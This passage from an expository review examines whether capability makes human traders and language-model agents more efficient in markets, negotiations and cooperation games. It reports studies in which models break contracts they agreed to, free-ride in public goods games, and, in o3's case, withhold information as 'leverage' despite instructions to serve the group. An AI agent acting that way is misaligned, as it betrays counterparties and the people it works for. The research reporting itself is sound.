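All six low-scoring markets produced the usual bubble and crash, but none of the nine high-scoring markets did. On average, prices differed from the share's value by about 67 units (70% of its average value) in the low-scoring markets and about 7 units (7.7%) in the high-scoring ones. This is one of the largest differences between high and low scorers in any experiment on people.

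High scorers in six of the markets knew that everyone present had scored above average. Prices were just as accurate in the other three, where they didn't know this. So high scorers did not need to be told that the other traders were competent, whereas the players in Spain apparently trusted or distrusted each other according to skill at chess. The traders' forecasts support the view that confusion was the main cause of the bubbles. Low scorers tended to predict that the current price would continue, while high scorers predicted the decline from the beginning.

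The comparison leaves out the middle 40% of people, so it exaggerates the difference between typical groups. The tests also measure skills very close to those the market requires. Racing to 60 and valuing a share with a fixed number of dividends both involve working back from the end. The 2015 version of *Cognitive bubbles* concluded that bubbles come from confused participants and questioned the relevance of such experiments. The published version (2017) concluded only that cognitive sophistication strongly affects how accurate prices are.

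### Accurate prices are not surplus

The high scorers' markets were not more efficient in the sense of creating more value for the traders. The seven traders in each market held 14 shares between them, which paid the same dividends regardless of who owned them or what they had cost. When Ana overpaid by 54, the seller gained 54. A bubble in this experiment transfers money between traders, sometimes a lot of it, without reducing the total.

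That makes the share market almost the reverse of Gode and Sunder's, where random traders in a double auction produce erratic prices but a nearly maximal surplus. Low-scoring traders in the share market produce wrong prices but lose no surplus, because trading could create none unless some traders disliked risk more than others. Outside the laboratory, wrong prices can destroy value by sending investment to the wrong companies, but neither experiment includes investment.

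Ability affects how much each trader earns. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues cite experiments by Brice Corgnet and colleagues and by Charles Noussair and colleagues in which traders with higher reflection scores earned more. When the total money in a market is fixed, those extra earnings come from the other traders. Noussair and colleagues also found that adding a futures market, where people agree now on the price of a later trade, reduced bubbles but let sophisticated traders profit more. Prices can therefore become more accurate while weaker traders lose more to stronger ones.

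Professionals only partly resemble the high scorers. In *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, Weitzel, Huber and colleagues (2018) ran 86 markets with 294 finance professionals and 384 students. The professionals' prices were significantly more accurate than the students', but the professionals still produced bubbles when traders started with a lot of cash or received more during trading. Weitzel and colleagues also surveyed professionals and students and found that cognitive skills did not explain the difference between the two groups. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018) conclude in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* that familiarity with such markets doesn't prevent bubbles either.

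### Language models and bubbles

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models, most of them from 2024, with 19 markets of people. Each model traded against copies of itself. The share being traded had a constant value of 14. In the human markets, the average price typically differed from this value by about 21, more than the share was worth. The difference was typically less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and about 5 for GPT-3.5, the oldest model.

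This seems to be a benefit of capability, but the stronger models did not earn more when all six traded together. Average final portfolios ranged only from 669 to 690, and GPT-3.5 finished slightly ahead of GPT-4o. One of the three mixed markets also had a clear bubble, though it was smaller than the bubbles human traders usually produce.

A larger comparison found that as models improve, bubbles can become more common before disappearing. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a market where six agents only forecast prices. The computer averages their forecasts of the next price, adds a dividend of 3 and divides by 1.05 to get the current price. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is also the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared forecast far above the true value produces a price almost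 as high.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 78 |
| GPT-4o Mini | None | 95 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 919 |
| o3-mini | All | 913 |
| o3 | All | 810 |
| People | 83% | 790 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 60 |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that to produce a bubble, a model has to be capable enough to project an accelerating trend, but not capable enough to work out the true value and stick to it. They have some direct evidence for the first condition, because Qwen3-14B always produced bubbles when it could reason before answering and never did when they switched its reasoning off. A model also has to make aggressive forecasts, which may be why o3 produced bubbles and some weaker models didn't.

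Capable models did not reliably steady a market they shared with other models. When six different models forecast together, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six produced bubbles when grouped with copies of themselves. Saxena and colleagues then put one stronger model with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend when this lost them money. Gemini predicted the other agents' forecasts and earned 536 a period, against 388 for the Qwen agents, but it also made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious and made bubbles slower to form, but it earned only 320, less than the weaker Qwen agents.

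The experiment pays each forecaster only for accuracy, so Gemini's earnings did not come out of anyone else's, and Saxena and colleagues' description of Gemini as exploiting the others isn't quite right. Bubbles do reduce earnings, because they make prices hard to predict. A perfect forecast earns 1,300, and six copies of Gemini 3 Flash would each earn that by forecasting 60 every time. Among the Qwen agents, Gemini used the best strategy it could find and earned 41% of that amount. The group's loss came from poor coordination rather than missed exchange, and making one member smarter did not remove it.

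Some of the apparent benefit of capability may come from memory. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and o3 all recognized the published experiment that Saxena and colleagues had copied, and the weaker models did not. Gemini sometimes referred to the pricing formula, which was not in the instructions. Recognizing the experiment didn't stop o3 from producing bubbles, but it makes the strongest models' calm prices weaker evidence that capability helps.

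Similarity between capable models creates a further risk. Ross and So (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated financial markets and found that models behave more alike as they become more capable. Adding more of these models made the market less risky when their shared reasoning was accurate, but their similarity was harmful when they all received the same misinformation, because their errors no longer cancelled out.

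## Do more capable language models strike better bargains?

Capability ought to matter more when two language models negotiate a contract than when traders bid in a large auction, because the models have to find good terms themselves, without as much help from the rules. Researchers can run thousands of such negotiations and compute exactly how much surplus was available, which Larsen could only estimate for car dealers. Comparisons between models are still hard to interpret because models differ in more than capability.

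### Nine models and a supply contract

Liang and Xu make the most direct comparison of capability tiers. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 40 units or about 80, while the seller considers the two equally likely. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

The payment only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so the total surplus depends only on the quantity. Each unsold unit wastes $30 and each missing unit loses a $30 margin, so the best order equals average demand. If demand follows a normal distribution, an order of 80 units creates about $2,160 in surplus when demand is high, and an order of 40 creates about $960 when it is low. A compromise of 60 units would create 83% of the available surplus when demand is high and 62% when it is low. The seller therefore needs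 the buyer's information to get the quantity right, but the buyer can gain by pretending that demand is weak.

In the equilibrium that Liang and Xu computed, the buyer and seller achieve essentially all of the first-best surplus, before discounting, despite this hidden information. A seller who moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer replies with a different contract. Every negotiation ends within two rounds. So a theoretical limit like the one that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved can't explain the surplus that the models lose.

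The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Tier | Negotiations ending in agreement | First-best surplus captured | Deals in which one side lost money | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | None | 1.25 |

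On average, efficiency rises with capability, as the claim predicts. But most of the rise comes from the low scores of two baseline models, GPT-4o-mini (84.6%) and Qwen2.5-14B (89.8%), the only two of the nine models that don't reason before they answer. The third baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, does reason and reached 98.7%, about the same as the flagships and more than the mid-tier average. Efficiency therefore doesn't rise steadily with tier among the seven reasoning models. The two models that don't reason are also among the oldest, so it is hard to say whether the lack of reasoning explains their lower efficiency.

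Among deals in which neither side lost money, Liang and Xu's experimental factors together explain only 7% of the variation in efficiency. They calculate that tier accounts for 66% of that explained variation, or less than 5% of the total.

The loss-making deals also come mainly from the two models that don't reason, GPT-4o-mini, which made such a deal in 36.2% of cases, and Qwen2.5-14B, which did so in 20.0%. Usually the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, probably because a buyer has to estimate sales while a seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs. A company would have good reason not to let these models sign contracts unchecked. But the buyer's overpayment goes to the seller, so these deals account for only 12% of the surplus the nine models lost. Badly chosen terms in deals acceptable to both sides account for 63%, and failed negotiations for 24%.

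Conversation seems to have helped the weaker models most. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the flagships still captured 98.3%, while the baseline models captured 87.7%, down from 91.0%.

### When time has a price

The flagship models also took the longest to agree. Liang and Xu gave the parties discount factors between 0.4 and 0.9 per round, which changes the ranking. Mid-tier models rank first with 68.0% of first-best surplus, while flagship models (65.3%) do no better than baseline models (65.4%).

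Individual models differ much more than the tiers do. Qwen3-Max, a flagship model, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model, both captured 98.7% before discounting. But Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average and kept only 50.8% after discounting, the lowest of the nine models, while Gemini-2.5-Flash took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%, the highest.

Flagship models take more rounds to reach a deal. Going by the average number of rounds, they still do better than baseline models unless each round costs more than about 15% of the deal's value, and better than mid-tier models unless it costs more than about 8%. They would probably stay ahead in most deals between software agents, but they might not if a manager had to approve every offer.

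Liang and Xu interpret the extra rounds as a search for better terms, but much of the time the models may have been haggling over the payment. Buyers who moved first proposed 77.8 units on average when they expected high demand and 41.6 when they expected low demand, so the quantity was nearly right from the start. These negotiations still took an average of 2.97 rounds, about as many as when sellers moved first and proposed a compromise of around 60 units.

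The stronger model also earned more by holding out. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, agreement took 2.46 rounds and the seller earned $931 on average. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, agreement took 2.03 rounds and the seller earned $680. The total surplus did not differ significantly between mixed pairs, which achieved 96.8% of first-best surplus, and pairs of the same model, which achieved 96.1%. If the stronger model gains mainly by waiting longer, two strong models that both wait could waste time without either gaining a larger share.

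When Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 put more effort into reasoning, it reached agreement in fewer rounds. It captured about the same surplus before discounting and more after. This suggests that the flagships' slowness comes from their bargaining style rather than from more reasoning.

Style also affects how well two capable models do together. Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus with a copy of itself. When it sold to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, the pairs captured only 91.9% and 94.0%, though they captured more than 98% when it bought from them. Two flagship models from different companies can therefore reach less efficient deals than two copies of a mid-tier model, and self-play may overstate how efficiently some models bargain with different models.

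### Better prices or more trade?

Whereas Liang and Xu invented the payoffs in their experiment, the agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded things that people owned. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents represented 69 Anthropic employees in a marketplace for used goods, with $100 each to spend. Claude first asked the employees what they wanted to buy and sell, and after that nobody could intervene. Anthropic ran four copies of the market, and employees exchanged goods according to the deals made in one of them. In two markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

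Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. The same person's agent paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was, and the extra $27 came out of the buyer's share.

The number of deals is a better measure of efficiency. In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. An item was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus seller, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057).

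Even a real difference here wouldn't show that Opus increased the total amount of trade, because each item can sell only once. If an Opus agent buys a lamp that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, the deal goes to a different user but the number of trades stays the same. A better test is whether a market has more trades when everyone uses Opus. The four markets produced 782 deals. The one that employees carried out, in which every agent was Opus, produced 186. The other three, two of which mixed Opus and Haiku agents, averaged 199. One market is weak evidence, but nothing here suggests that giving everyone the better agent increased trade.

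A deal may also create little or no value. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Participants didn't clearly prefer what Opus got them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. They may also have cared less about a few dollars than about whether they got something they wanted.

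### Agreement is easy

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks, such as renting an apartment or ordering food, in which the parties have to settle other terms as well as the price. Each model played both buyers and sellers. Only 0.6–8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, but the average agreement captured 57–67% of the maximum joint surplus. The average was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and lowest for InternVL3-38B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

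In these tasks, the parties can use the price to divide any gain, so any deal below the maximum total could be improved for both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within about 5% of the maximum in 21.2% of its agreements, more often than any other model, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. Gemini reached such deals less often than Claude but had a higher average, so it wasted less overall.

AgenticPay's overall score makes the difference in efficiency between Gemini 3.1 Pro (42.3 out of 100) and InternVL3-38B (22.9) look larger than it is. The score also rewards an equal split, so a deal that creates the maximum surplus but gives all of it to one side earns no points for quality. The two models' average surplus differs by only 10 percentage points.

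When price is the only issue, capability seems to add almost nothing to the total surplus. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models haggle with a simulated buyer or seller whose behavior the researchers controlled. As in Barry and Friedman's price negotiation, the parties could lose surplus only by failing to agree. GPT-4o-mini agreed in only 52.2% of the cases where a deal was possible, while the other twelve models nearly always did. But a simple program that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer agreed 99.9% of the time, as often as the best model.

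The models differed much more in how much of the surplus they kept for themselves. Across all cases where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 won 69% of the surplus, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 52%, and the simple program 39%. This resembles Gode and Sunder's auction, where very simple rules captured nearly all the surplus and skill mostly affected who got it.

A model that demands more can also close more deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The model with the largest share of the surplus also had the highest agreement rate. It opened with aggressive demands, then conceded enough to close the deal. As a buyer, the most accommodating model had both the smallest share and the lowest agreement rate. The same skill may therefore help a model both create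 surplus and claim it.

But when Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller models, getting a larger share conflicted with reaching more deals. Training the models to imitate examples roughly doubled their share but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, then brought back the deals but lost some of the extra share.

### Knowing what the other side wants

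Models might reach poor deals because they don't know which terms matter to the other side. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms including price, color and warranty. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The table shows payoffs on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal. The last column counts a failed negotiation as zero.

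| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Total when they agreed | Negotiations that failed | Total including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood what the buyer wanted, but it tended to offer those things without asking for enough in return. Barry and Friedman found something similar in the shopping mall negotiation, where the developer's ability benefited the store but not the developer.

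The information made agreements somewhat more efficient, but when only the seller had it, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. If failures count as zero, that condition had the lowest total of the four. Cosentino and colleagues ran only 100 negotiations per condition, so the rise in failures could be chance.

Cosentino and colleagues also required the models to name something to concede and something to ask for before each offer. The agreements were no closer to Pareto-efficient, and when each side knew the other's priorities, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. Simple advice alone hadn't clearly helped Steinel and colleagues' students either. The models' final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how important price was to each side.

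The results with DeepSeek-R1 were similar, but two models aren't enough to show whether greater capability would solve the problem.

### Contracts that may go wrong

The car negotiations ended once the parties agreed. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested models that had to agree on a supply contract without knowing how well it would work out. A caterer promises weekly deliveries, but ingredient prices can change, food can spoil and shipments can go missing. The models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached agreement in 159 of their 162 negotiations.

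Sajja and Zimmermann tested every pairing of buyer and seller in six versions of the task. In four versions, all nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the other two, which were highly unpredictable, only seven pairings did so in one and three in the other. Overall, about 15% of the contracts failed to benefit both parties.

Some loss is unavoidable when nobody can predict prices or spoilage. But even in the version where most of the models failed, a simple program that gradually lowered its demands could find contracts that benefited both sides, without knowing the other side's private information. The models never included contingency clauses, such as one allowing a substitute dish after a shortage, unless Sajja and Zimmermann prompted them to. Even then, the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfill.

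The models also often broke contracts. Sajja and Zimmermann gave them ready-made contracts and a partner that kept to them as long as the models did. As the customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. As the supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke it first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6-Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. Making the contracts easier to fulfill didn't lower these rates much.

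The basic instructions told the models only to maximize their own payoff. Breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the models were also told either not to break the contract first or about future dealings with the same partner. The breaches therefore seem to depend more on the models' goals than on any inability to follow a contract.

A customer who withholds the last payment doesn't reduce the surplus from that contract, because they already have the food. But a supplier who expected this might demand payment in advance or refuse to sign, and both sides could then lose. Groups of people had a similar weakness in Morgan and Tindale's experiment, where they bargained better than individuals but broke more agreements.

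### Instructions and rules

A model's results also depend on who instructs it. Liang and Xu describe a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) in which 286 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators that then took part in 182,812 negotiations. Warmer language affected both whether agents agreed and how much value they created. Such effects make models harder to compare, because instructions that work well for one may work badly for another.

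In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on how often items sold, or on prices after Anthropic adjusted for sellers' asking prices. Employees gave those instructions in interviews of less than ten minutes, while people in a competition had more reason to refine theirs.

Some instructions may mainly affect how the parties split the surplus. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the discount factors in the instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split, but only 7% of the explained variation in efficiency. When new instructions improve an agent's results, the agent may therefore be getting a larger share of the same total.

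Rules can also make up for some differences between models. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 trials per condition with two models. Requiring offers in a fixed format raised the models' agreement rates from about 97% and 93% to 100%. In an auction designed so that bidders do best by bidding their true value, one model always did so, while the other did in only 3.3% of trials. With either model, the item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time. The study was small, but its results fit the evidence from markets that good rules can produce an efficient outcome without much skill.

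### Training models to sell

Comparing models from one family removes many of the differences between manufacturers. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models as sellers, with 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They used reinforcement learning to reward each model for its own payoff and penalize it for failing to agree, formatting messages badly or taking too long. The trained sellers then negotiated with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

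Even before training, the larger Gemma models tended to score higher as sellers. But general capability predicted seller scores poorly. The untrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.525, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504). These scores measure only the seller's own payoff. Tabacof and Joglekar also cite a 2024 study that found larger models were not necessarily better bargainers.

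Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model at two learning rates, one three times the other. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. The table shows how training changed each side's payoff, on a scale from 0 for that side's worst possible contract to 1 for its best.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Lower rate: seller | Lower rate: buyer | Lower rate: total | Higher rate: seller | Higher rate: buyer | Higher rate: total |
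|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | +0.025 | −0.013 | +0.011 | +0.034 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| 4.5 | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the lower rate, the two largest sellers improved the most, but about 90% of their gain came from the buyer, so their totals hardly changed. Only the 4.5-billion-parameter model clearly raised the total. At the higher rate, the buyer lost about half as much as the two largest sellers gained, and larger models raised the total more. A larger model could therefore seem to add more or less to the surplus than a smaller one, depending on how Tabacof and Joglekar trained it.

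The length of training could also have affected where the gains came from, because the models in the table had 104 training steps at the lower learning rate but only 56 at the higher one. Each model had only one training run at each rate, and the two smallest have a different internal design from the others. The table also leaves out negotiations that failed either before or after training, so it doesn't show any surplus gained or lost through changes in how often the models reached agreement.

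At both rates, the two largest sellers made at least three-quarters of their gains on distributive terms. At the higher rate, they also learned to name their terms at the start. The largest model did so in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0% before training, perhaps because the buyers' counteroffers stayed close to the opening proposal. Tabacof and Joglekar trained only the sellers, so the experiment can't show whether a trained buyer would resist these openings, or whether the two sides would then spend longer bargaining over the same surplus.

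## Do more capable language models sustain cooperation?

Sajja and Zimmermann's models often broke their contracts when they could gain more by doing so. Without a contract, cooperation depends entirely on resisting such temptations. At Warwick, more intelligent people did this better than others when another round was likely. Experiments on language models have had conflicting results on whether capability has the same effect, partly because the experimenters gave their models different goals.

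### A shared fishery

In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, language models share a resource, such as a lake full of fish, and lose it if they take too much. Stronger models made the resource last longer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that smaller models consistently used it up despite good intentions.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishery. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 units of fish. The fish they leave double before the next round, up to that limit, so together the agents can take 50 units a round forever. They need only 35 to survive, or 7 each.

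Despite this wide margin, all five agents survived the twelve rounds in only 21 of 40 runs. A program that took ten units per agent every round would never have failed. Most of the eight models are small or mid-sized, so the strongest current models might do better, but the problem evidently persists in newer models.

### Contributing to a common pot

In the main experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each player starts a round with 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before the players share it equally. If all seven share one pot, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for each token they contribute. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, although each player would turn 20 tokens into 32 if everyone contributed everything.

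Players can also join a group whose members reward or penalize each other from a separate allowance of 20 tokens. Including that allowance, each player ends a round with 52 tokens under full cooperation and 40 if nobody contributes. A reward moves one token from the giver to the recipient. A penalty destroys four tokens, one from the player who imposes it and three from the recipient.

The last column of the table gives the share of the 12-token gain that each model captured, calculated from its average payoff.

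| Model | Reasons before answering | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Payoff per round | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 46.8 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 41.4 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 45.7 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 48.1 | 67% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 37.0 | −25% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 41.5 | 12% |
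| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 43.7 | 31% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 43.5 | 29% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 39.8 | −1% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. o1-mini was the clearest free-rider. It contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and its explanation in one case was that contributing nothing maximized its own payoff. In a human experiment with a similar design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

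Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that training models to reason may impair cooperation. The payoffs make this less clear. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but captured much less of the gain, apparently because its copies spent more on penalties. o3-mini contributed more but earned less at higher reasoning effort, and at high effort the players ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed. That result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run.

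The reasoning models also differ from the others in how their developers trained them, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones don't fit as neatly into these two groups.

### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Ten of its 38 games involve cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Cooperation rates in these games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed far less in games that test coordination or strategic reasoning.

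If capability drove cooperation, successive models from different developers should move in the same direction. They don't.

| Product line | Oldest model | Next model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | None | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

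The fall in cooperation at OpenAI may be limited to its small models, since the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso reports that who developed a model is a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it reasons. He attributes this to differences in training, though he can't tell from his data which part of the training matters.

Among models from a single developer, capability might still help. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated 69–72% of the time, and its small Haiku models about 40%. But the Haiku models played against other language models as well as simple programs such as tit for tat, while the larger ones played only against the programs. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in under 5% of rounds after its opponent defected. The cooperation rate of such a responsive model depends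 heavily on its opponents, so the difference in opponents may explain some of the gap between Anthropic's models.

The same problem affects the comparison between GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's smaller models. But little of GPT-5 Mini's low cooperation rate can be due to its opponents, because it cooperated only 10.5% of the time even after its opponent had just cooperated.

### The last round

Most of these games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Backward induction therefore predicts defection in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, as it did for the students at George Mason. Affonso found three patterns of play.

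Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost every time in round one and still did so about 57% of the time in round ten, when nobody could punish a defection. People in similar games cooperate in the last round only 10–20% of the time. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but concedes that they may simply not be using backward induction. Most of the fall to 57% may come from games in which the opponent had already defected.

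Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one, more than 54% of the time through round nine, and never in round ten. A selfish player in a well-known model of reputation behaves the same way, cooperating while that encourages the other side to cooperate and defecting once it no longer can.

GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. This could result either from working backwards from round ten or from treating each round as the only one. The second explanation seems more likely to me, because Affonso quotes output from round seven that describes defection as the dominant strategy without mentioning the end of the game.

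Surplus differs a lot between these patterns. In his prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Two players who cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth get 28 points each, against 30 for full cooperation and 10 for steady defection, so they capture 90% of the available gain. The loss from last-round defection stays small as long as neither player anticipates it and defects in round nine. Better strategic reasoning could lead players to defect earlier and earlier, although Gemini 3 Pro evidently stopped well short of that against the programs it faced.

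### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a simulation in which agents have no incentive to withhold help. Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company over 20 rounds. Each task needs four pieces of information, which are scattered among the agents. Agents can ask for any piece and send any piece they have while keeping a copy. Sending doesn't affect the sender's own revenue, and the researchers instruct every agent to maximize the revenue of the whole system.

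A simple program completed about 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed, sending whatever others requested and submitting each task as soon as it could. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of that number, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%.

Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out whether models were unwilling to cooperate or just incompetent. When software answers every request truthfully, the model only has to ask for information and submit tasks, so a low score indicates incompetence. When software makes all the requests, the model mainly has to answer them, and the researchers interpret a low score as unwillingness. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the simple program's total.

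| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The result for o3 fits their interpretation fairly well. It could clearly do its own part of the work, and 39% of the private notes it wrote each round mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. Withholding doesn't fully explain the result, though, because o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it had everything it needed.

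I don't think unwillingness to share explains o3-mini's score. When nothing was automated, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. Automating the requests gave it no new reason to refuse, yet its output fell by two-thirds. It still answered 77% of requests, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks that were ready to submit, down from 95%. Submitting a task earns the agent money and requires no help from anyone, so an agent that merely disliked sharing would have kept doing it.

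Another possible explanation is that the automatic requests overwhelmed o3-mini. Messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, which implies that the total nearly doubled, from about 450 to about 820. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes mentioned withholding or leverage, which supports this explanation. The test therefore seems to measure both a model's willingness to help and its ability to handle many messages. GPT-5-mini also submitted fewer of its finished tasks when requests were automated, so its low score may partly have the same cause.

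Small changes to the task raised output substantially. Paying the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, to 49% of the simple program's. Giving GPT-5-mini the best procedure in three short steps doubled its output, to 77%. A model that can follow these steps but doesn't find them itself has a gap in its planning, which greater capability might close. The effect of the bonus is harder to explain as a planning gap, because o3 already had instructions to raise the group's revenue.

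Yadav and colleagues also state that capability does not predict cooperation. They found a correlation of only 0.16 between the models' output and chess-style ratings of general quality. But with eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and theirs is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment shows that a more capable model can do much worse than a less capable one from the same company, but it provides very little evidence about the general trend.

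### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in such dilemmas, with and without ways to bind themselves. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small Qwen3-30B. The researchers prompted each model to maximize its own points.

In games played once, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and earned less than the others by doing so. A player trying to maximize its own payoff should defect in these games, so the other models' defection doesn't count against their capability.

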